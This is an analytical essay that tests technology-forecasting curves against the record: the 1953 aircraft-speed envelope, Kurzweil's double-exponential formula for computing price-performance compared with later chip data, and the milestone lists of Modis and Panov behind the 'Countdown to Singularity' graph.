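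The most famous success of an envelope curve is a forecast of speed. The technology writer Kevin Kelly describes it in his 2009 Technium essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, drawing on a book by Damien Broderick. In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft since the Wright brothers, because planes took decades to develop and the generals wanted to know what to fund. According to Broderick, the curve implied that vehicles could reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Kelly says that even the most optimistic enthusiasts of 1953 had not expected a landing before about 2000.

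The aircraft speeds in Kelly's essay do not give this forecast. They rise from 60 kilometres an hour in 1905 to 1,215 in 1953, doubling every eleven years. At that rate, an aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 kilometres an hour, around 2003. Reaching it by 1957 would have required growth of about 120 percent a year from 1953.

Including rockets makes the curve much steeper. The German V-2 reached about 5,700 kilometres an hour in 1944, and an exponential curve drawn from the aeroplane of 1905 through the V-2 reaches orbital speed in 1957. The Air Force may have drawn its curve differently, but it must have been much steeper than one based on aircraft alone. The V-2 had been flying for a decade by 1953, although Kelly writes that none of the technology for spaceflight existed then. Most of the forecast followed from the forecasters' decision to treat a rocket without a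 pilot as the successor to the aeroplane.

The same line became inaccurate soon after its success. It puts the top speed at more than 100,000 kilometres an hour by 1969. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 that year on their way back from the Moon, and nobody travelled faster in the following fifty years. In a later post on The Technium, Kelly describes a talk in which George Whitesides of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic extended a similar curve and calculated that vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases in speed resumed. Kelly comments that not every such curve continues.

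Uncrewed probes have gone much faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 kilometres an hour in 2024 by falling towards the Sun. Adding that point would extend the envelope, but the graph would then have little to do with how fast people can travel. Even this speed is far below the old line.

The airspeed record levelled off too. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes it as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, a record set in 1976 by the SR-71, an American spy plane. By his account, nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor. Engineers already knew how to fly faster, since the X-15 rocket plane had reached about 7,270 kilometres an hour in 1967, but it did not qualify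 for the record because it needed a bomber to carry it into the air.

Two members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, disagreed about passenger aircraft in a thread called *thechnology*. One argued that airliners would still be on the curve if not for the oil embargo and government bans on supersonic flight over land, so the technology was not to blame. The other replied that this made no difference to the forecast. He wrote that exponential growth often ends at barriers nobody expected, and that few people in 1970 would have predicted that noise or pollution would stop American aviation. His argument is the better one for reading a progress curve, because a forecast based on the curve has to match what people actually build. He added that governments had tried to keep the trend going after it stopped making sense, and that the result was Concorde, which lost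 money.

### Whether a successor always arrives

Kurzweil notes that a new computing paradigm has taken over from an old one at least four times. These few cases are the direct evidence that it will happen again. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of another success when nothing else is known, gives a probability of five in six for the next transition and only five in nine for all of the next four. Even these figures are too high, because people chose computing as their example after it had succeeded.

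Defenders of the envelope answer that a need outlasts the devices that serve it. Kelly's example in The Technium is American railways. The network doubled every decade until 1890, he says, and an enthusiast at that time could have predicted hundreds of millions of kilometres of track a century later. The actual figure was below 400,000. (His starting point of 37 kilometres in 1830 can't be right for that growth rate, because doubling every decade would give only about 2,400 kilometres by 1890, when the real network had passed 250,000.) But Americans also built highways and airports, and the distance they travelled continued to grow.

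The example works because Kelly replaces length of track with distance travelled. If he had chosen the top speed of passenger travel instead, the same history would show no lasting successor to the jet airliner. Whether transport kept progressing therefore depends on the quantity charted, which is much easier to choose once the outcome is known.

Kelly is open about this kind of change. He says camera makers raised the number of pixels exponentially until buyers had enough, and attention then moved to speed and performance in low light. Chip makers went from counting components to counting transistors and then transistors per dollar. He concludes that Moore's law, "redefined", will never end. This is a reasonable description of how engineers move on to new problems, but it is seriously flawed as a forecast. If a flattening curve always counts as a reason to plot something else, no evidence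 could show that progress had stopped. A claim about successor technologies can be tested only if someone fixes the function and its unit beforehand.

The slope of a curve may change even when the unit stays the same. Kelly uses hard disks to show how a stack of S-curves can produce what he calls an unwavering trajectory. Yet he also reports that IBM raised storage density by about 25 percent a year until 1991 and then aimed for 60 percent, and that the rate passed 100 percent in the late 1990s. A forecaster who extrapolated the 1985 rate would have underestimated density in 2000 by a large factor.

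The choice of examples is also a problem. Kelly collected as many cases of exponential improvement as he could find, which can't show how common they are. He does name several functions without one, among them the top speed of electric motors, the fuel economy of cars, the hardness of steel and the yield of sulphuric acid from its ingredients. Most technical progress, he says, is neither exponential nor steady. Few people draw long-run graphs of steel hardness, so a reader who sees only the published curves will overestimate how often successors arrive. (He put solar cells on the list as well, which turned out to be a mistake. The price of solar electricity fell by almost 90 percent in the following decade.)

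He attributes exponential gains to making things smaller. Larger or faster machines need more energy, while smaller circuits use less material and power for the same result. Gordon Moore joked that if aircraft had improved like chips, a modern airliner would cost $500 and circle the Earth in twenty minutes, but be the size of a shoebox. The explanation gives a reason to expect successor technologies in computing and data storage, but not in transport. It also implies a limit, because parts can't shrink below the size of atoms.

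Another defence of envelope curves is that the economy has so much inertia that past trends are more likely to continue than not. In *Turning Point*, a paper about whether exponential growth is coming to an end, Ayres (2006) repeats this argument from his earlier defence of envelope curves and calls it the strongest argument for continued growth. Inertia is a good reason to expect the next few years to resemble the last few, but a weaker reason to expect an invention that nobody has made yet.

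Alexander applies the question of successors to artificial intelligence in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog. He is answering people who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is close, because it would need a new paradigm. His reply is to ask how new the paradigm would have to be. He lists the main discoveries behind today's language models:

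- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason step by step in 2024

He treats the list as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back the last common ancestor of AGI and today's models would be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. A successor that branches off after 2017 would be a much smaller step than one that has to start again from the 1960s.

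The same question applies to the computing graph. The move from relays to vacuum tubes was a much deeper change than the recent branching of AI chips from GPUs, so counting both as paradigm shifts overstates how many times one technology has successfully replaced another.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten also credit Alexander with arguing that AI companies are content to enlarge their current systems, and would all search hard for a new paradigm if that stopped working. Some of them doubted that the search would be quick. One argued that a system that keeps learning after its release would need a different kind of training from the start, so companies could not add this ability to a language model later. Another thought the obstacle was mostly cost, and that companies would find the problem more attractive once scaling slowed. Money and effort would remove the obstacle that Alexander blames for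 the end of the airspeed record, but it would still be unclear how long a discovery would take. On his list, modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, and the transformer came only seven years after that.

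## Fitting a growth law to the computing record

The 49 machines that Kurzweil plotted on a semi-log graph in 2001 form an upward curve, which he took as a sign of double exponential growth. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) prints a new version of the graph and describes its shape as a roughly straight line. Both descriptions are plausible for the twentieth century, because the early machines are so scattered, but they lead to very different forecasts. The upward curve that Kurzweil fitted in 2005 gives about 80 times as much computing per dollar in 2023 as his later data show.

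### Two feedback loops as equations

Kurzweil derives the upward curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t for time. The constants are c₁ to c₄. He starts with two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so twice the knowledge gives twice the computing for the money. The second assumes that people add to their knowledge at a speed proportional to the power of their computers. Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows like money at compound interest:

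W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

This is an ordinary exponential, and V is one too, because it is proportional to W. To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil adds the resources that society puts into computing, N, and assumes that they also grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing society has, which is the amount it spends times what each dollar buys. The growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), so the growth rate itself rises exponentially, at the rate c₄. The solution is a double exponential:

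W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

Kurzweil measured only V, of the three quantities that change over time, using the speeds and prices of old machines. Knowledge has no unit, so nobody can test the two proportionalities separately. For N, he cites the exponential growth of the economy, which he says returns after every recession to the level it would have reached without one. He does not estimate any of the four constants.

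Small changes to these assumptions give very different growth. Suppose discoveries get harder to make, so computers have to become four times as powerful to double the speed of discovery. With constant resources, W then grows only with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. Kurzweil considers his own assumption conservative, since the gains from a better circuit and a better algorithm multiply rather than add. But he shows that with stronger feedback, where knowledge grows at a rate proportional to any power of itself above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date.

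He rejects that result because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the data match a double exponential. The choice of growth law therefore comes from the data, and the equations only show one way such a curve could arise.

The appendix also derives a double exponential in a second way. Kurzweil argues that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n × log(n), and by analogy he adds a term to the growth of knowledge, W: dW/dt = W + W ln W. He gives the solution as W = exp(e^t). It should be exp(e^t − 1), which is also a double exponential. This derivation does not include growing resources, so even a perfect fit to the computing record could not show that growing resources caused the acceleration.

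### The formula and its constants

Kurzweil's fit to the twentieth-century data, with S as calculations per second per $1,000, is

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

The fraction in brackets is 3.4. For the year 2000 its exponent is 1, so log₁₀ S is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, and $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023 the exponent is 1.23. Since 3.4^1.23 is 4.505, log₁₀ S is 27.03 − 11 = 16.03, and $1,000 buys about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so he forecast that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023.

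The doubling time in this formula falls smoothly from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023. This agrees fairly well with his description of the record, in which the doubling time falls from three years to two and then to one.

The formula has the same shape as the double exponential Kurzweil derived from growing resources. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2 percent a year. In his equations, the growth rate is proportional to N, society's resources for computing, so those resources should also have grown by only 1.2 percent a year. They grew far faster than that. By Nordhaus's figures, the share of computers, software and office equipment in the American capital stock rose 23-fold between 1945 and 2000, and the stock itself also grew. If the growth rate of computing had risen 23-fold too, the doubling time would have dropped from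 about 2.4 years in 1945 to five weeks in 2000. Kurzweil's equations can produce a curve of the right general shape, but with realistic resources they produce far too much acceleration.

The constant at the end of the formula is also much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Consider a rival formula with other constants:

log₁₀ S = 15 × (29.4/15)^((year − 1900)/100) − 20

It gives the same values as Kurzweil's for 1900 and 2000. In 1950 it is about nine times higher, a small difference for a period in which Nordhaus's costs per calculation varied 1,500-fold within six years. In 2023 it is fifty times lower, at 2.1 × 10¹⁴. The old machines can't settle which of the two is right, and the forecasts differ by almost two orders of magnitude. (It is easy to pick good constants in hindsight, of course. Nobody had a reason to prefer these in 2005.)

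Even the 2005 book gives two different dates for when $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a summary of the book's argument, cites a passage in the main text that gives the early 2030s, but the formula in the appendix reaches that level around the end of 2025.

### What $1,000 bought in 2023

The 2024 graph shows the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's forecast, reports that the book's data begin with Konrad Zuse's Z2 computer and end with Google's TPU v5e chip. In *AI escape velocity*, a conversation with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, Kurzweil gave the starting value as 0.000007 calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar and the final value as 130 billion.

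That makes 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000 in 2023, about 1/82 of what the formula gives. Inflation explains part of the gap, since the 2024 book uses 2023 dollars and American consumer prices rose by a little over half between 2005 and 2023. If the formula is in 2005 dollars, adjusting for inflation reduces the gap to a factor of about 50. The formula gives 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for 2017, so by this measure computing was about six years behind the formula.

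Kurzweil's talks are an unreliable source for the total growth. On the radio programme Science Friday he gave it as 75 quadrillion-fold, but the rise from 0.000007 to the 135 billion he mentioned there is only 19 quadrillion-fold. A transcript of another talk, published by The Singju Post, suggests where the larger number came from. He had just mentioned a newer Nvidia chip with half a trillion calculations per second, and the rise from 0.000007 to half a trillion is 71 quadrillion-fold.

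The growth factors in the book allow a fairer test, because a ratio does not depend on which year's dollars the formula uses. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. This agrees with the talks. Honigmann, reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, gives 12 million calculations per second per dollar for 2005, and 11,200 times that is 134 billion. (The review's figure for today, 48 billion, does not fit either the talks or the book's growth factor.)

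Between 2005 and 2023 the formula rises about 220,000-fold, twenty times the record's rise. The rest of the 82-fold gap existed when the book appeared, because the formula was about four times above the best machine of 2005. A more cautious forecast of doubling every 18 months, the popular version of Moore's law, would have been more accurate. It gives a 4,096-fold gain over those 18 years, which is too low by a factor of less than three.

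The choice of the final machine was also generous. Google's chip does 393 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 130 billion per dollar implies a price of about $3,000. Google did not sell the chip, and outside estimates of its price ranged from $3,000 to $6,000. The chip is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so using either that speed or the $6,000 price would make the shortfall about 160-fold.

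### How the 1939 start straightens the line

The book also reports that a dollar bought about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. That year, the PDP-1, an early computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation, could carry out about 100,000 operations per second. Dividing the growth factors by one another gives the doubling time for each part of the record.

| Period | Growth in the later data | Doubling time in the later data | Doubling time in the 2005 formula |
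|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | about 12,000-fold | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1959–2005 | about 140 million-fold | 20 months | 18 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months | 12 months |

Under the formula, the doubling time falls by more than half. But in the later data it lengthens slightly and then shortens slightly, as expected from a steady exponential with some noise. Computing improved slightly faster after 2005 than before, but it did not come close to the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001.

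Much of this steadiness comes from the starting date. The 2001 graph covered the whole century, and its slow early decades made it curve. In a note on the new graph, Kurzweil explains that he begins with programmable computers to keep the machines comparable, which is a good reason. But he adds that approximate data for older devices show the trend going back at least to the 1880s, and it can't have had the same slope that far back. From 1939 to 2023 the doubling time averages about 19 months. If we extend that line back to 1900, a machine that cost $10,000 in 2023 money would have needed sixteen years for a single calculation.

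Real machines of that period were much better. The Burroughs adding machine of 1905 did 0.016 calculations per second per $1,000 on Nordhaus's figures, in 1998 dollars. In 2023 dollars that is about 0.0086, slightly more than the 0.007 of Zuse's Z2, which came 34 years later. Neither figure includes an operator's wages. The average doubling time from the Burroughs to Google's chip is 26 months, compared with 19 months from the Z2. Replacing the Z2 with a 1939 machine that had ten times its price-performance would lengthen the average only from 19 to 20 months.

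The Burroughs adding machine also fits the double exponential poorly. For ENIAC in 1946, Kurzweil's formula gives 0.34 calculations per second per $1,000 and Nordhaus's figures give 0.52, so the two scales roughly agree. For 1905, the formula gives 0.000024, about 1/670 of what the Burroughs achieved. The expensive census machines in Kurzweil's early data pull the early part of his curve far below the best price-performance of the time.

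### Three growth laws for five machines

The table below compares three growth laws for a record that includes the Burroughs. All values are calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023 dollars, and each law was fitted by least squares to the logarithms of the five points. The last column assumes no progress until 1939 and steady exponential growth afterward, in line with the wartime break in trend that Nordhaus found.

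| Machine | Record | One exponential | Double exponential | Flat, then exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs, 1905 | 0.0086 | 0.000023 | 0.0014 | 0.0083 |
| Zuse Z2, 1939 | 0.007 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.0083 |
| PDP-1, 1959 | 81 | 2,100 | 26 | 52 |
| Best machine of 2005 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Google TPU v5e, 2023 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 5.4 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 7.3 × 10¹³ |

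A single exponential fits badly. It is more than 300 times too low for the adding machine and more than 300 times too high for the Z2, because it uses one growth rate for both the mechanical and the electronic decades. The double exponential fits much better, but it can only bend gradually, so it is still 35 times too high for 1939. The trend with a break is never wrong by more than a factor of 2.5. It has three constants (a level, a date and a rate), the same number as Kurzweil's formula for the double exponential.

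With only five points, the first one determines which growth law fits best. If the record starts instead from the value Kurzweil's formula gives for 1900, the best double exponential comes within about a factor of seven of every machine. The record looks like smooth acceleration if it starts with the census tabulators, but like a long standstill followed by a sudden change if it starts with the adding machines. The adding machines should get more weight in a graph of the best price-performance.

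The fits also give different projections. Between 2023 and 2030, the single exponential rises 11-fold, the trend with a break 21-fold, and the double exponential about 270-fold.

### Growth rates of recent chips

Measurements over a decade or less have mostly shown slower growth than any of these long-run curves. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) focused on GPUs, which by then were much cheaper for a given speed than ordinary processors, supercomputers or rented computing. It used theoretical peak speeds for 32-bit arithmetic and launch prices from Wikipedia, and found that the best price-performance rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which means it doubled every three to five years.

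They also checked real performance, using old copies of a web page with the benchmarking company Passmark's ranking of the best-value GPUs. The top scores appeared and vanished from one copy to the next, which suggested errors, so they followed the 95th percentile of the top fifty. That score doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in about 12. They compared this with longer trends of tenfold growth every eight years over 75 years, and every four years over the most recent 25.

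AI Impacts saw a lower rate throughout the 2011–2017 data, but no slowdown within that period. The researchers also acknowledged a weakness of such work. They kept getting unbelievable results and searching for the mistakes behind them, which removes surprising errors but leaves believable ones in place.

A low rate among GPUs is compatible with Kurzweil's 11,200-fold gain since 2005. His comparison uses the best machine at each point in time, so it includes the one-off gains when ordinary processors gave way to GPUs and then to AI chips. A study of GPUs alone omits those gains. Its rate is the better guide to the next few years unless a new kind of chip arrives, in which case it will be too low.

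*Trends in machine learning hardware*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, found that price-performance grew faster in a later set of chips, doubling every 2.1 years for GPUs designed for machine learning and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

In 2023 a contributor to an online forum added a recent graphics card to Kurzweil's plot and argued that all figures of this kind were too low. The contributor reasoned that a study of a few recent years covers only one technology, and that every technology slows down as it matures. The contributor also claimed that the century-long curve was already doubling in less than a year, and that any ten-year forecast made from an exponential trend in the past hundred years would have been too low. If the curve held, the contributor expected roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with tenfold from an ordinary exponential.

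The point about narrow samples is good, but the rest is weaker. The graphics card did 21.4 trillion operations per second for $270, or about 7.9 × 10¹³ per $1,000, which is 1/135 of what Kurzweil's formula gives for that year. The claim about past forecasts does not hold for Kurzweil's later data either, since extending the growth of 1939–1959 to 2005 would have given a figure sixteen times too high. The contributor's own estimate of a 0.93-year doubling time gives about a 180-fold gain over seven years, or 230-fold if the doubling time keeps shrinking as it does in the formula, rather than a thousandfold gain, though that figure was admittedly rough.

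Other forum members asked what theoretical reason there was for a double exponential, and one pointed out that transistors can't be smaller than atoms. The contributor replied that the curve shows price-performance, so it could keep rising if chips became cheaper to make without becoming faster. That is true, but prices would have to fall enormously to make up for slower progress in the chips themselves.

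The latest estimate from Epoch AI covers 24 types of AI chip sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, the researchers divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them. They counted an operation on 8-bit numbers as half an operation on 16-bit numbers, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years that includes Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 2.1 years.

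Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A growth law fitted to the first half of the data would show near-stagnation, while one fitted to the second half would match Kurzweil's fastest forecasts. The choice of method also matters over so short a period, because the values for the first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40 percent a year. In a longer comparison on the same page, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, which again implies a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

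Epoch AI's figure is an average of what customers bought, and most bought from Nvidia, which has high profit margins. It also relies on peak speeds and a single representative price for most chips. The best value in the data was Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. In 8-bit arithmetic that is 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000, less than 1/200 of what Kurzweil's formula gives for the end of 2025. Even this comparison favors the chip, because Epoch AI priced it at what Google paid its manufacturing partners.

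If growth continued at 49 percent a year, seven years would bring a 16-fold gain, much closer to the ordinary exponential forecast for 2030 than to the thousandfold one. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figure, which AI Impacts cites, is a similar rate of tenfold every 5.6 years. Both rates amount to a doubling about every 1.7 years.

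## Choosing milestones from biology and human history

Whoever chooses the events for a milestone graph also determines its shape, because the graph plots only the events' dates and the gaps between them. With a computing graph, readers can at least try to check the speed and price of each machine.

Kurzweil drew the first version of his "Countdown to Singularity" graph from his own list of milestones. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) did not use that version because he could not tell where its dates came from. He analysed another graph in Kurzweil's book, which uses a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting firm in Switzerland. Modis published his sources, so we can follow how he made the list.

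### From thirteen lists to 27 milestones

Modis began with 20 milestones he had brainstormed with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice could be biased. He therefore gathered twelve lists by other people for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). They include Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, several books on human origins, and a list sent to him by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He added a thirteenth list of his own, which the other twelve had influenced. He counted 302 dates across the thirteen lists, although his appendix has only 283.

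The lists were made for different purposes. Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Sagan wanted to fit cosmic history into a single calendar year, with a day standing for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. He lists fifteen events between 620 million and 41 million years ago, one for each calendar day, and his last eleven events are one calendar second apart. The calendar therefore determined the spacing of more than half of his 47 entries. Modis noticed this problem but kept the list.

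The dates are also uncertain. Modis had to supply exact dates for three of the lists himself. His sources' dates for the control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. One source dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, and others date it to about 5,000 years ago. Modis supplied a date of 15,000 years ago for the museum's entry on anatomically modern humans, while another list gives 110,000.

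To combine the lists, he plotted all the dates as a histogram and tried different bucket sizes. He settled on buckets that widen logarithmically further back in time, chosen so that each caught one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became the date of a "canonical milestone". This gave him 28 milestones, though the version of the list he published in 2003 has 27 entries, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet.

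Many of the older entries contain several events because the buckets are wide. The milestone at 430 million years ago covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, insects, amphibians, trees and reptiles. Sagan's list dates these events from 570 million to 330 million years ago, so a single date represents a span of 240 million years. Among the recent entries, modern physics and the transistor are separate milestones only 50 years apart.

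The next entry, "first mammals, first birds, first dinosaurs", is dated 210 million years ago. That is about right for mammals, but the sources date birds anywhere from 300 million to 140 million years ago, and the oldest undisputed bird fossils are about 150 million years old. If Modis had listed birds separately at 150 million, the 71-million-year gap between this milestone and the first flowering plants would have been split into gaps of 60 million and 11 million years. Another entry combines the first primates with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. It is dated 54.6 million years ago, more than 11 million years after the asteroid hit.

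Modis wanted to measure complexity, for which he admitted there was no satisfactory definition. He assumed that the importance of a milestone equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, then

complexity added = constant / time to the next milestone

On this formula, the milestone that combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy added about 135 times as much complexity as agriculture, because the next milestone came 45 years later, compared with 6,100 years for agriculture. It also added about five million times as much as the milestone that includes the Cambrian explosion. The formula uses only the reciprocals of the gaps between dates, not any measurement of organisms or machines.

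Modis defends the assumption of equal importance by saying that he used only the greatest milestones, which must be of comparable importance. But the greatest milestones can still differ widely in importance, just as the richest person in a country may have ten times as much money as the tenth richest.

### Do other people's lists give the same line?

Kurzweil used these lists to answer the charge that he had picked his points to fit. He plotted fifteen lists together to argue that the straight line does not depend on his selection. The points form a thicker band than in his own graph, which he attributes to disagreements over dates and what to include. He then presented Modis's canonical milestones as the same data with the noise removed.

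The fifteen lists are a fair answer to the suspicion that Kurzweil invented the pattern, but they are weaker evidence than fifteen independent observations would be. Two of them are by Modis, and many of the others cover only part of the period. Britannica's stops at the advent of modern humans, and the museum's stops at Columbus. Modis wrote that he added his own list partly because the other authors neglected the twentieth century. Among the thirteen lists behind the canonical milestones, only his mentions the transistor, the structure of DNA or the Internet. The steepest part of the line, which matters most for a forecast, therefore comes from one person's judgement.

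A better test is a list by someone who had never seen any of these. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled one about the same time. It has 20 entries, which he calls biospheric revolutions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. According to Korotayev, who asked both men, neither knew of the other's work. Panov used 30 sources, 18 of them by Russian scientists, and none of them appears in Modis's references.

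The table shows the two lists for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, with the nearest dates side by side.

| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Mammals, birds, dinosaurs: 210 million | Reptiles come to lead on land: 235 million |
| Flowering plants: 139 million | |
| Primates, asteroid collision: 54.6 million | Dinosaurs die out, mammals lead: 66 million |
| First hominids: 28.5 million | Burst of new apes: 22.5 million |
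| First orangutan: 16.5 million | |
| Humans and chimpanzees diverge: 5.1 million | Hominids separate from other apes: 4.4 million |
| Stone tools, *Homo erectus*: 2.2 million | Stone tools, *Homo habilis*: 1.8 million |
| *Homo sapiens*: 555,000 | Fire, *Homo erectus*: 650,000 |
| Fire, *Homo heidelbergensis*: 325,000 | Standardised stone tools: 400,000 |
| Human DNA types diverge: 200,000 | |

Korotayev calls the correlation between the lists in this period really weak. The events often differ, and Modis lists ten, three more than Panov. Each of Panov's dates is within a factor of 1.3 of one of Modis's, and the average difference is a factor of 1.2. This is only slightly closer than chance, because Modis's dates are so densely spread over this range that a date picked at random on a logarithmic scale would differ from the nearest one by a factor of about 1.25 on average.

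The lists agree much better on the last 40,000 years. All eight of Panov's entries from the Upper Palaeolithic to 1950 have a rough counterpart in Modis's list, including agriculture, writing, the age of Buddha, the fall of Rome and the Renaissance. History textbooks in both Moscow and Geneva use these as standard chapter divisions, so two authors who share no sources can still have learned to divide the past in the same way.

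Korotayev says he too had serious doubts about the selection, descriptions and dates in both lists. He changed his mind when he fitted a hyperbola to each and got almost the same formula. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, assumed that the revolutions follow one scaling law and extended it backward to calculate that chemical evolution before the first life took five to seven billion years. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so on that estimate most of that evolution must have happened elsewhere.

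### Six epochs as one process

Even if everybody agreed on the milestones, there would still have to be a reason to put trilobites and transistors on the same line. Kurzweil gives one in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He defines evolution as a process that creates patterns of increasing order, and divides it into six epochs according to where the information is:

1. Physics and chemistry: information in the structure of atoms.
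2. Biology: information in DNA.
3. Brains: information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology: information in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. "The universe wakes up": intelligence spreads through matter and energy everywhere.

The last two epochs are forecasts. Kurzweil links the epochs through a mechanism he calls indirection, in which each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before to create the next. DNA made it possible for animals to develop brains, and human brains, with the help of an opposable thumb, made technology. He also says that the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while the capacity of computers doubles roughly every year.

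The sequence is a plausible history of what had to exist before what, but it does not imply that the pace must continue along a single trend. A slow process can produce a fast one, just as a fire that takes a week to build can burn down in an hour. The brain and computer figures show a very large jump in speed, which would fit two separate trends at least as well as a single smooth one.

For one trend line to describe both biology and technology, a biological milestone would have to represent as much change as a technological one. The compilers would have to search both records equally closely and keep the same scope throughout. Similar causes would also have to drive the pace in both, because otherwise the trend could stop at any time without contradicting anything known about evolution.

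There is no common unit for comparing the first mammals with the first aeroplane, and the two can't be dated with the same precision. Historians can often date an invention to the year, while geologists couldn't separate two events that happened 45 years apart 400 million years ago. The shortest gaps can therefore appear only among recent milestones.

The gaps between milestones get longer in Kurzweil's own first epoch. He writes that atoms began to form a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang and molecules a few million years later, but life took billions of years more. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) treats this early cosmic development as a separate, decelerating pattern. "Countdown to Singularity" starts with life, so it leaves out this slowdown.

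Looking more closely at his data, Modis found another long stretch without acceleration, with major events roughly evenly spaced from about 800 million to 20 million years ago. Sagan's listing of one event a day may explain some of that regularity, but the even spacing is still hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's description of smooth acceleration through the whole of biology.

The best case for a common cause comes from research on feedback. More people make more inventions, and inventions allow more people to live. *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* applies the same idea to fossils. A greater variety of organisms makes their communities more complex, and complex communities allow still more variety. Both loops can produce faster-than-exponential growth. This argument is more serious than a resemblance between two lines because it concerns quantities we can estimate,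 such as world population and the diversity of fossils. But while it explains the growth of populations and biodiversity, it does not explain why the first orangutan should be a milestone or when the next milestone should come.

### The line that leads to humans

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of Kurzweil, objects that such milestones are arbitrary. For example, Modis later changed the order and dates of two of his milestones. His 2002 list puts the appearance of *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and the taming of fire 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) starts with fire, 700,000 years ago, and puts *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago.

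Combining many lists can average out arbitrary choices like these, but it can't remove a bias that all the compilers share, such as their obvious focus on the human lineage. After the flowering plants, every biological entry in Modis's list is about primates or human ancestors, apart from an asteroid included in one entry. The list narrows from all of life to mammals, then apes, then one genus, one species, and finally a few literate societies, covering fewer organisms in more detail at each step.

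A smaller biological group is always younger than the larger group that contains it, so milestones chosen from nested groups can appear to accelerate towards a living species. For example, mammals appeared roughly 200 million years ago, the dog family about 40 million, the genus *Canis* perhaps six million, the grey wolf something like a million, and the domestic dog perhaps 20,000. The gaps shrink from 160 million years to less than one million, but this does not mean that evolution was speeding up towards dogs. Kurzweil's chart includes the same kind of series: the class of mammals, the primates, the ape superfamily, the hominid family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*.

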